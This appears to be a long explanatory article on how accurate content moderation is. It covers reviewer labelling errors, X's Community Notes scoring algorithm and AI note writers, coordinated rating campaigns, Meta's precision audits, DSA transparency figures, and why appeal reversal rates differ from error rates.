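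They prefer this to permanently assigning some reviewers to labelling, which can waste the reviewers' time when there is little left to learn. A more elaborate version estimates harm from features that posts share, so a label for one type of post improves the estimates for others. A real platform would need this because it has too many types of post to learn each one separately.

OLBACID assumes that reviewers are always right and that each type's average harm never changes, so it would do little for the dialect greeting. With 450 wrong labels out of 500, the range would lie entirely on the harmful side, and no post with the greeting would enter the labelling queue. Such posts could reach a reviewer only through the ordinary queue, when there was room. The same would happen if a harmless word became a slur after the system had come to leave up posts containing it. A platform that uses such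 a rule still needs some random audits, since these don't depend on the system's current estimates.

### Wrong labels, and models that shape their own training data

Random mistakes by reviewers push the classifier's scores toward the middle of the range. If reviewers mislabel 20% of posts at random, they will label 20% of harmless posts and 80% of obvious violations as violations. A classifier that fits these labels well will score every post between 0.2 and 0.8, so a platform that removes posts scoring above 0.8 would remove nothing automatically.

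The ranking of posts stays the same, however, and a platform that knows the error rate e can correct the scores:

corrected score = (score − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e = 0.2, a score of 0.74 becomes 0.9. This correction works only if reviewers are equally likely to mislabel any post, so it can't fix the labels on posts containing a phrase they all misread. Lu and colleagues describe a related risk in their library of past cases, where many nearly identical cases with the same wrong label can outweigh the correctly labeled ones.

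A classifier can also influence the labels it later trains on. Suppose reviewers misjudge the greeting 10% of the time when they work alone, but 40% of the time when the screen shows them the classifier's wrong verdict. Their decisions would then include four times as many wrong labels, and a classifier retrained on those decisions would be more likely to repeat the error. The experiments on automation bias make this plausible. A platform can reduce the risk by collecting some labels from reviewers who don't see the classifier's verdict, and by recording which reviewers saw it.

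Agarwal and colleagues point out that the classifier, the people who hear appeals and the auditors may all misread the rule in the same way. Appeals then fail and audits look good, so neither check reveals the mistake. As with second reviewers, choosing people with different backgrounds would help. Developers should also avoid testing a classifier on the posts they used to tune it, because it will do better on those posts than on new ones. A platform that trains on its audit samples should therefore set part of each sample aside for testing.

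### Does training on corrections make classifiers better?

There is little public evidence on this. No platform discussed here has published a comparison of the same classifier before and after training on successful appeals. Roblox says its latest voice classifier has 92% higher recall than the first version, with a false-positive rate of 1%, but it doesn't separate the effect of appeals from that of other improvements. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model that labels content according to a written policy, lists feedback from moderators and appeals as future work.

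The closest figure to a before-and-after comparison from a large platform comes from Meta's moderation of breast cancer content. After the Oversight Board's ruling in January 2021, Meta improved how Instagram recognizes mentions of breast cancer in text, and used more training data and more human review. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that in 30 days in early 2023, these changes sent 2,500 additional items to human review that the system would previously have removed. Meta doesn't say how many of them the reviewers restored or left up, so the figure doesn't show how many errors the changes prevented. The 15 wrongful removals in late 2024 show that some errors continued.

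Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, tested a new moderation model live on videos that users had reported more than five times. *VLM as Policy* (2025) says that the rate of user reports fell. However, the experiment tested using the model, not retraining it on feedback. The fall in reports also doesn't show how many videos that broke no rules the model stopped promoting.

The experiment at Xiaohongshu comes closer to testing corrections. Lu and colleagues used 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which 20 expert moderators had labelled at four levels of risk. A change in policy altered the labels of 10,000 posts. The system's average precision fell from 84.6% before the change to 82.9% after the researchers updated the library of past cases, and its recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned model's precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1%.

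This shows that new labels can change a system's decisions without retraining. But if the altered posts were spread evenly, experts gave new labels to about 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases. A platform that relied on appeals would have far fewer corrections, and they would come from the users most willing to complain.

Stack Overflow's "unfriendly robot" was a classifier that flagged rude comments for moderators, who could decline the flags. In *How to fix Stack Overflow*, a post on a personal blog, the user lunarwatcher (2024) estimates that by 2024 about 95% of the flags that reached moderators were wrong, because the comments had changed and the classifier had not kept up. One flagged comment read "you deserve a hug !". If the estimate is roughly right, moderators were steadily producing corrections that either never reached the classifier or failed to improve it.

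## Can users' helpfulness ratings do the work of reviewers?

Reviewers are scarce, so some platforms ask volunteers to judge whether posts are misleading. On X, formerly Twitter, contributors to Community Notes write short, sourced notes on posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses the ratings to choose which notes everyone sees.

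The ratings only determine which notes are shown, and a post with a note stays up. The ratings also don't directly retrain the classifiers that remove posts, unlike reports and appeals, which platforms can use as training labels.

The programme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and at first a note needed only a majority of favourable ratings. In March 2022 X replaced this rule with one that requires approval from people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). This resembles choosing a second reviewer with a different background from the first.

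### How the algorithm scores a note

A note criticizing a politician can win a majority simply because the politician's opponents turn up to rate it. X's algorithm tries to separate that kind of support from broader approval. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

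The algorithm infers the viewpoints by finding the values for all raters and notes that best fit the ratings, so people who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the last term is positive and accounts for some of the approval. The note's own helpfulness accounts for the rest.

Suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and there are two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

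| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Camp +1 | 90 of 90 say helpful | 40 of 50 say helpful |
| Camp −1 | 0 of 10 say helpful | 40 of 50 say helpful |
| Share who say helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For note A, the values give 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the second, which matches the ratings exactly. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note appears only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5. Note A fails and note B passes, although note A is more popular.

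The algorithm also pulls each note's helpfulness towards zero, so that a few early ratings can't publish a note. Laprevotte calculates that this has about the same effect as adding nine ratings that contribute nothing:

helpfulness = average after subtracting the other terms × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

Note B still scores 0.46 with 100 ratings. With 20 ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.34, and it would need about 36 ratings to pass. A note that everyone rated helpful would need 12.

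A favourable rating can lower a note's score. Suppose note B has just reached 0.40 with 36 ratings, and the next "helpful" comes from a lenient rater whose usual rating is 0.7. That rating adds only 0.3, which lowers the average to 0.398.

X has added several checks to this basic model. It sets a higher threshold when a surprising number of raters call a note incorrect, given how they would normally rate it (X, 2025). In March 2025 X began holding every qualifying note for 30 minutes to collect more ratings, and for up to three hours if a second model predicted that the note would lose its Helpful status. By 2026 the stated limits were 30 and 60 minutes. Another model, introduced in November 2025, lets notes be published with fewer ratings. A note's status locks two weeks after the note is written.

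New contributors can only rate notes. They earn the right to write them by raising their rating score, which goes up when their ratings match a note's eventual status, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). This rewards careful rating, but it also rewards guessing what everyone else will decide, as an accuracy target for reviewers does.

### Why most notes never appear

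X showed about 11% of the notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Few notes are rejected outright. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 1.85 million notes written by January 2025, 7.9% were rated Helpful, 4.0% were rated Not Helpful and 88.1% still needed more ratings.

Many of the waiting notes may have deserved to appear. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 of them that met all the other main conditions and found that 34% would pass if they got more ratings like the ones they already had. But raters' time is limited, as reviewers' time is, and among notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 44% had received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

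Laprevotte proposes that X publish a note, subject to some safeguards, once its ratings are at least as strong on eight measures as those of five notes X has already shown. On past data, this rule would have added about 36,000 notes. X sometimes asks randomly chosen users to rate a note, and 86% of their ratings of the added notes were favourable, compared with 87% for notes that X published but the new rule would not have.

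Notes that do appear often come late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that notes take a median of 6.2 hours and a mean of 21.7 hours to reach Helpful status, not counting the time before they are written. For misleading posts about health, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 10.4 hours until the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reach a verdict.

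Contributors may give up when so few of their notes are published. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports high turnover among note writers, but no clear evidence that having a note published makes people write more.

### AI writers that learn from the ratings

The ratings do train other models, including ones that write notes. Since September 2025, X has let developers run AI programs that propose notes, while people still do the rating. The largest program is X's own Community Writer, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe. All of them work on Community Notes. The program uses ratings at four stages:

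1. A model predicts which posts will get a Helpful note, based on which earlier posts did.
2. Two versions of Grok, X's large language model, research the post and draft notes. One of them has had extra training on what raters found helpful.
3. Other models reject weak drafts. One compares each draft with 100 recent notes that succeeded and 100 that failed.
4. After a note has at least three ratings, another model predicts its final status and deletes it if success looks unlikely. This model uses the number of ratings of each kind from the left, centre and right of the viewpoint scale.

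In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but received only 22% of all ratings. It therefore needed about a quarter as many ratings per shown note as all other writers combined. Total notes shown per day rose 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

This training also has a selective labels problem. If raters split along political lines over an accurate note, the note doesn't reach Helpful status, and the first model learns that similar posts are unlikely to get a Helpful note. A note deleted after a handful of ratings can't collect later ratings that might have shown the deletion was a mistake. The system could therefore become more efficient by avoiding the subjects where people most need reliable notes. Miller and colleagues don't report whether this has happened.

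*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed a training method that might help note writers. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft, instead of a single score. The training could also reward new ways of presenting the evidence.

Comparisons of AI and human writers depend on which posts each group covers. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted 31,464 AI notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. But AI writers get lists of posts that users have already flagged as misleading, and they can choose the most promising ones.

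Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But the AI notes usually came later and had fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for the human notes. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average helpfulness (0.21) than the human notes (0.18).

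The AI's advantage also varied with the rater's viewpoint. On the 0-to-1 rating scale, it was about 0.10 for raters in the centre. The published regression implies about the same advantage for raters at −0.5, on the left, but only 0.01 for those at +0.5, on the right. An AI writer can therefore raise average ratings without persuading the people whose agreement a note needs most.

In February 2026, X also launched Collaborative Notes, a feature that lets contributors revise AI drafts through ratings and suggestions. Grok writes the drafts, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes and 211,850 ratings and suggestions. Feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when it challenged the draft's main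 claim. But X showed them less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them.

### Are the notes accurate, and do they slow false posts?

*Fact-check?* (2026) examines 19,042 posts users had asked Grok to verify. Its figures imply that a note flagging the post as misleading appeared on about 7% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. More than a third of the notes shown on "true" posts added context or corrected a detail rather than disputing the main claim. Grok makes mistakes too, so these figures are not error rates, but they suggest that notes appear mostly on the right posts and that the great majority of false posts get none.

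An older study that Miller and colleagues cite found that 97% of the notes it checked about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That is a good result, but the subject has plenty of authoritative sources, and notes on breaking news may be less accurate.

People share a post less after a note appears on it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) examined 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. It compared posts that received a note with a weighted mix of others whose engagement had followed a similar path before the note appeared. Reposts fell by 46% after the note appeared. Another study cited by Miller and colleagues found that notes reduced spread by an average of 62% and roughly doubled the odds of the author deleting the post.

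*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023), by contrast, found no sign that the notes reduced engagement when the programme expanded. Engagement with misleading posts fell, but engagement with fact-checked posts that weren't misleading fell in parallel. Delays in adding notes can explain much of the difference in findings. According to research that Laprevotte cites, about 80% of a post's engagement comes before the note appears. Cutting the remaining 20% by 46% reduces the total by about 9%. If only 7% of false posts get a note, and those posts are no more popular than the rest, sharing of false posts as a whole falls by less than 1%.

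Notes don't seem to change corrected users' posting habits either, according to *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026).

### Coordinated raters

People can try to manipulate the ratings to hide a good note or publish a bad one. In Laprevotte's simulations of the current system, a single established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted, while five accounts together could promote only 4%. Laprevotte's proposed rule would reduce suppression to 6% but raise promotion to 18%.

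Using real ratings, Selvam and colleagues, who include members of X's team, found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. They tested only the core model, without X's other defences, and X has since added protections against this kind of attack.

Some users also try to suppress notes in practice. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a note on a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy posted by an account called Shadow of Ezra. The note reached Helpful status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it had lost its status. Reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing suggests the campaign worked, though notes also lose their status when ordinary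 raters disagree with the early raters.

### Meta's version

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and introduce notes based on X's open-source algorithm. Meta's *Community Notes* (updated in September 2026) says that notes don't replace content moderation or limit a post's reach, whereas fact-checkers' ratings could lead to demotion. A post's author can ask for other contributors to review a published note, which stays visible in the meantime. Meta reported in September 2025 that it had published about 6% of proposed notes. Meta doesn't plan to allow AI writers, but people may use AI to help write the notes they submit.

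Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out when it expands the programme. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, recommends at first leaving out countries with:

- repressive governments and weak civil societies, until Meta can show that it protects contributors' identities;
- a history of large disinformation networks;
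- a crisis or long-running conflict;
- persistent obstacles to internet access.

The Board's opinion also advises Meta to delay where it can't handle the local languages, and to be extremely cautious where several social divisions overlap. Meta gave the Board only limited, confidential data, so the opinion relies mostly on research about X.

The Board asked Meta to report every six months on how it weighs these factors in each country. Meta says in its *Community Notes PAO* (2026) that it is implementing this "in part" and will discuss the form of the reports. By September it was testing the programme in 16 Latin American countries but had not begun publishing notes there. These countries include Nicaragua, whose government has jailed and exiled many critics, so the Board's first condition already matters.

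### Does agreement across viewpoints mean that a note is true?

Agreement is good evidence when both camps can tell accurate notes from inaccurate ones, even if one camp is reluctant to admit it. Suppose contributors write 100 accurate and 100 inaccurate notes on an ordinary subject, and the same number on a divisive one. The two camps judge each note independently, and it appears if both approve it.

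| | Ordinary subject | Divisive subject |
|---|---|---|
| First camp approves | 80% of accurate, 20% of inaccurate | 90% of accurate, 60% of inaccurate |
| Second camp approves | 80% of accurate, 20% of inaccurate | 20% of accurate, 5% of inaccurate |
| Accurate notes shown | 64 | 18 |
| Inaccurate notes shown | 4 | 3 |
| Share of shown notes that are accurate | 94% | 86% |

On the divisive subject, most of the notes that appear are still accurate, but 82 of the 100 accurate notes stay hidden. Requiring agreement therefore keeps precision fairly high but greatly reduces recall.

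The evidence from X fits this pattern. The Oversight Board cites a study which found that X never showed notes on 74% of the misleading posts for which contributors had proposed accurate ones. According to Poynter (2024), fewer than 6% of about 15,000 notes reached Helpful status in the three days before the 2024 US election, and only about 13% of all the notes were about the election. During the riots in Southport, England, that year, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, and only one post received a note. Some of those posts may not have needed a note, but very likely more than one did.

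Hidden notes also tend to be on posts that are about as misleading as those with visible notes. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* used GPT-5.4 mini to rate how misleading posts were, from 0 to 1. Posts with visible notes averaged 0.73, and those with notes still awaiting ratings averaged 0.72. The model's ratings are crude, since true posts in a separate test averaged 0.58. Still, a platform shouldn't treat the absence of a visible note as evidence that a post is accurate.

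Agreement between rival camps can also be wrong. If both are prejudiced against a minority, they may approve a false note about it. The Board considers this risk greatest where the minority has few contributors. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X's model makes the risk worse by using only one viewpoint dimension, which X says it does to avoid overfitting. In a country divided by religion, language and caste, a note can win support from both ends of that dimension while everyone in a smaller group objects. More dimensions could help, but only if the group has enough raters for the algorithm to detect the division.

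Helpfulness ratings therefore work better as an addition to reviewers than as a replacement. Raters choose what to judge and may leave a post unjudged for days or for good, which is unacceptable for something like a credible threat. For misinformation, European fact-checkers suggested to the Board that certified fact-checkers' notes could appear automatically, or that their ratings could count for more. That would get accurate notes onto divisive posts sooner, but some users would trust the notes less if professionals could publish them without the other side's agreement.

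## How often are moderation decisions wrong?

Nobody knows the right answer for every post, so a platform can estimate its error rate only by reviewing some decisions a second time. It can audit a random selection of decisions or use the ones that users appeal, and the two methods give very different figures.

### What Meta's audits find

In December 2025, Meta published its first estimate of how many of its removals worldwide are correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff relabel a sample of posts the company acted on and calculate precision, the share that broke a rule. Meta gives the result as a 95% confidence range, such as 98% to 99%. A simple random sample would need about 2,300 posts for a range that narrow, or about 14,000 if precision were near 90%.

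The people who label the sample also make mistakes, so Meta may ask two people to label a post and a third to settle any disagreement. Suppose 90% of removals are right and each labeller independently misjudges 5% of posts. A single labeller would measure a precision of only 86%, because correct removals outnumber wrong ones and so more of them are misjudged. Two labellers and a tiebreaker would measure about 89.4%.

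Independent mistakes by the labellers therefore make Meta's removals look slightly less accurate than they are, while mistakes they share with the original reviewers make the removals look more accurate. Meta runs the audit itself and publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't check for either kind of mistake.

| Precision | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | more than 90% | more than 87% |
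| End of the first half of 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

The first row comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and the second from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% to about 8%. Some of that drop could come from the measurement, which covers most but not all of Meta's enforcement and which Meta is still extending.

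Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all posts in the third quarter of 2025. This is far lower than an error rate of 10% because it measures the same mistakes as a share of all posts, not just of removed ones. If people publish 100,000 posts and Meta removes 900 of them, 90 by mistake, then 10% of the removals are wrong, and Meta has wrongly removed 0.09% of all posts. The 10% figure matters to someone whose post has just been removed, and the 0.09% figure to someone about to publish one. The share of all posts wrongly removed also falls whenever people publish more harmless posts, even if Meta's decisions get no better.

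Meta estimated more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in that quarter, according to Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. Together, that is about 570,000 a day.

Meta gets these numbers by estimating precision separately for each kind of violation, multiplying each error rate by the number of removals, and adding up the results. Suppose it removes 300 million posts as spam, with 95% precision, and 8 million for violence and incitement, with 70% precision. Then 15 million of the spam removals and 2.4 million of the violence removals are wrong. Overall precision is about 94%, but applying that figure to the violence removals would give an estimate of only about 450,000 mistakes.

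A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled wrongful removals for "a very brief period", without giving the cause or the length. At 570,000 wrongful removals a day, doubling the rate for three days would add 1.7 million mistakes but raise the quarter's total by only about 3%.

Meta has checks for faults of this kind. According to its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), new software first runs without being able to act, while reviewers check what it would have done. After launch, Meta monitors the number of actions, appeals and successful appeals, and engineers may investigate anything abnormal.

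### Why the platforms' accuracy figures can't be ranked

The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the reports on the second half of 2025 were the first to use a common template, which should make platforms easier to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results for eight social networks.

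The table's last column is calculated from the other three. It estimates what share of the items in each platform's test broke a rule.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
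| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

TikTok's software has an accuracy of 91.8%, so it makes 82 errors in every 1,000 items. Its recall is 93.8%, so it misses 6.2% of violations. Its precision is 97.6%, so it also acts wrongly on some innocent items, equal in number to about 2.3% of the violations. Together, the errors equal about 8.5% of the number of violations, so 82 errors imply about 964 violations in 1,000 items.

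If the three figures for each platform describe the same set of items, Facebook tested its software on a set where violations were rare, while nearly everything in TikTok's set broke a rule. High precision is much easier to reach when most items break a rule, so TikTok's 97.6% and Facebook's 96% don't show whose software is better.

TikTok's recall appears to measure the share of *detected* violations that software handled alone, so a video that nobody detected wouldn't lower it. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that automated systems dealt with 93.8% of the violating content without a person reviewing it first, which is the same number as TikTok's recall.

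Taken literally, YouTube's reported recall means that its software catches only about one in 670 violations. More likely, the figure is low because YouTube counts only what the software removes by itself, and the system usually flags a video for a person to judge. For advertisements, YouTube reports a recall of 99.96%.

Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all describe the same set of items. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be almost 90% or higher, whatever the mix. Snapchat may have averaged results from different countries.

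Facebook's software missed nearly half of the violations, but its accuracy still rounds to 100% because almost nothing in the set broke the rules.

Comparisons over time are also difficult when a platform changes what it counts. TikTok (2025) counted about 27.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025. For the second half it counted 112 million, but that total includes advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments. Social Media Today gives about 104 million for the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automated. If software judges comments more or less accurately than videos, including comments changes the error rate even if the software stays the same.

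### How many violations do platforms miss?

An audit of removed posts can't find violations that are still up. Meta's main public evidence on these missed violations is prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Meta estimates it by labelling a sample of views.

| Prevalence | Third quarter of 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
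| Graphic violence, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Graphic violence, Instagram | not given | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |
| Nudity, Facebook | not given | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Nudity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | not given |

At a prevalence of 0.2%, someone who looks at 2,000 posts can expect to see about four that break the rule on graphic violence. Prevalence measures what users are exposed to, which depends on what people post as well as on moderation. Meta attributes the increase in graphic violence in 2026 to real-world events.

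Changes in labelling can also affect the figures. Meta says that nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" in late 2025 because it had changed how it trains reviewers, which affects how they label the samples. It also announced that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report showed less nudity on Facebook. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but the change in measurement at about the same time may also have contributed. Labelling one set of samples by both methods would separate the two effects.

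Prevalence also can't be converted into recall. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 views are of rule-breaking posts, a prevalence of 0.1%. If removals prevented another 100 such views, the platform stopped half of the total, but if they prevented 9,900, it stopped 99%.

Complaints from people who reported a post give a minimum count of the violations that a platform wrongly left up after a report. In the first half of 2025, Facebook received 1.94 million complaints in the EU about posts it had left up after a report, and it then removed about 190,000 of them. On Instagram, complaints about other users succeeded more often, in 31% of cases according to Meta (2025). These figures leave out violations that nobody reported and those where the person who reported the post did not complain after the first refusal.

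How often platforms act on initial user reports is harder to interpret. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed?* (2026), a study of the same late-2025 reports by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, finds that Facebook took nine actions for every 100 items that users reported as illegal, while X took 64. Facebook may be missing more violations, or its users may report more legal posts.

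The rate of action also depends on whether it is measured per notice or per reported item. Facebook took 1,116 actions on notices from trusted flaggers in those six months, about one for every two notices. But a notice can list many items, and Facebook took only three actions per 100 reported items.

Independent testers look for violations directly. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati cites several tests by the Danish organization Digitalt Ansvar. One found self-harm content circulating among girls on Instagram. Another found that Snapchat recommended drug dealers' profiles to children, even after repeated reports. Testers choose subjects where they expect to find failures, so the results don't estimate a platform's overall error rate. They show that a small group can be heavily exposed to violating content even when its average prevalence is low.

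Digitalt Ansvar has also estimated that content stays up for an average of 12 days on TikTok, 16.5 on Facebook and 18 on Snapchat before the platform acts. A few very old posts can raise these averages a lot, so a typical post may come down much sooner.

### Do errors differ by language?

Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate for Facebook and Instagram together was 4.1% in the EU in the first half of 2025. Meta also gives a rate for ordinary posts in each of the 24 official EU languages.

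| Language | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 24.7% | 9.1% |
| Italian | 23.1% | 6.6% |
| Spanish | 20.6% | 6.1% |
| Dutch | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| Danish | 16.2% | 22.1% |
| English | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 16.8% |
| Slovenian | 5.9% | 12.2% |

All 48 language figures are higher than the overall rate of 4.1%, so the overall rate must include decisions that the language figures leave out. These probably include the roughly 146 million account closures made by software, most of which nobody contests. The language figures are the better measure of how often Meta reverses automated decisions about posts.

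Reversal rates differ widely between languages, but the cause is unclear. Meta reported 2,961 Spanish-speaking moderators for the two platforms in late 2025, three who spoke Estonian and one who spoke Maltese. Staffing doesn't seem to explain the rates, because Meta reversed more than three times as large a share of Spanish decisions on Facebook as on the other platform, even though the two share moderators.

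Meta may reverse a small share of its decisions in a language because its software works well, but it may also do so because few people appeal or because the reviewers understand the language too poorly to recognize a mistake.

Companies' accuracy figures can't be compared yet. Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke theirs down by country instead of by language, and that Pinterest gave no breakdown. None of the eight platforms has moderators for all 24 languages, and LinkedIn, X and Pinterest have none who speak Danish.

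### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Appeal statistics, including the overturn rate, depend on users to find the mistakes. The European Commission reported in February 2026 that users had contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since the DSA took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. The 30% applies only to contested decisions, so it is not the error rate for all moderation decisions.

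The Danish study gives the figures for each social network in the second half of 2025.

| Platform | Complaints per month | Reversed in full or part | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2,513,000 | 46% | 1.9 hours |
| Instagram | 1,413,000 | 40% | 0.2 hours |
| Facebook | 1,082,000 | 30% | 1.1 hours |
| X | 105,000 | 6% | 104 hours |
| YouTube | 67,000 | 27% | 4 hours |
| Pinterest | 55,000 | 28% | 7.3 hours |
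| LinkedIn | 25,000 | 69% | 7 hours |
| Snapchat | 21,000 | 12% | 11 hours |

About three in four complaints to X never reached a decision. Of those that did, roughly 24% succeeded, which is close to YouTube's rate.

For YouTube, Maynard counts 7.0 million complaints over the six months from the same official data, only 9.6% of which led to a reversal. The Danish figure corresponds to about 0.4 million complaints. The counts probably differ because YouTube reports advertisements separately in parts of its data, and Maynard adds the separate totals together. The two counts agree closely on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat.

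Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. People appeal 30% of the wrongful removals and 5% of the correct ones. That makes 30 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. Reviewers who never make a mistake will reverse 30 of the 75 decisions, or 40%, although only 10% of the removals were wrong.

The same 40% is compatible with very different error rates, depending on who appeals.

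| People with a wrongful removal are | Share of removals that were wrong |
|---|---|
| as likely to appeal as others | 40% |
| twice as likely | 25% |
| 6 times as likely | 10% |
| 20 times as likely | 3% |

A stricter appeal procedure also makes the original decisions look more accurate, because it reverses fewer of them. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, a single reviewer would reverse 42% of the 75 decisions, while Meta's procedure, which requires two reviewers to restore a post, would reverse 33%.

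A platform may also reverse a decision that was reasonable at the time. For example, a shop that lacked a required document may supply it with the complaint, or a suspended user may prove their age. This could partly explain the high reversal rates at online shops, which Maynard calculates as 93.5% for SHEIN and 90.3% for Google Shopping.

TikTok's figures show how much the two kinds of measure can differ. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the EU in the second half of 2025. If 2.4% of the 259 million actions it took on its own initiative were wrong, as its precision for automated decisions suggests, it made about 6.2 million mistakes. Since it can't have corrected more mistakes than it made, some of the reversals must have had other reasons or concerned other decisions, unless its true error rate is higher than 2.4%.

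### What reversals can still reveal

The error rate for removals is at least the share of all removals that were rightly reversed. The table shows this minimum for Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Rule | Complaints per 100 removals | Share of complaints that succeeded | Posts restored per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 23.8 | 54% | 12.8 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 13.7 | 55% | 7.6 |
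| Bullying and harassment | 23.0 | 17% | 4.0 |
| Violence and incitement | 17.6 | 16% | 2.8 |
| Hateful conduct | 21.4 | 12% | 2.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 2.6 | 94% | 2.5 |
| Spam | 3.6 | 27% | 1.0 |
| All removals | 9.5 | 35% | 3.3 |

Facebook reversed 12% of appealed removals for hateful conduct and 94% for cybersecurity. It still restored the same share of all removed posts under both rules, because people appealed hateful conduct removals about eight times as often.

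The figure for fraud is more worrying. Facebook restored about one in eight posts it had removed under this rule, so the error rate for fraud removals was probably at least that high. The shares are approximate because some of the restored posts were removed before the period began. Meta also warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

The audits suggest that appeals leave most mistakes uncorrected. If about 10% of Facebook's EU removals were wrong, as the audit found worldwide a few months later, restoring 3.3% of the removals corrected at most a third of the mistakes.

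Closed accounts show a similar pattern. Instagram closed 43.7 million accounts in the EU and restored 4.6 million after complaints, or about one in ten. It restored 8% of the accounts closed for "account integrity", the category that made up most of the total, but 26% of those closed for reasons other than account integrity or fraud (1.7 million of about 6.4 million). Even if many users in this last group got their accounts back by supplying new information, a first decision that the platform reverses about a quarter of the time is a poor basis for an immediate ban.

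If the rules, the appeal form and the reviewers have not changed, a sudden rise in successful appeals about one rule probably means that something has gone wrong with the software. The rise can reveal a bug within days, while a quarterly audit may hide it in a three-month average.

### Machines, people and the two together

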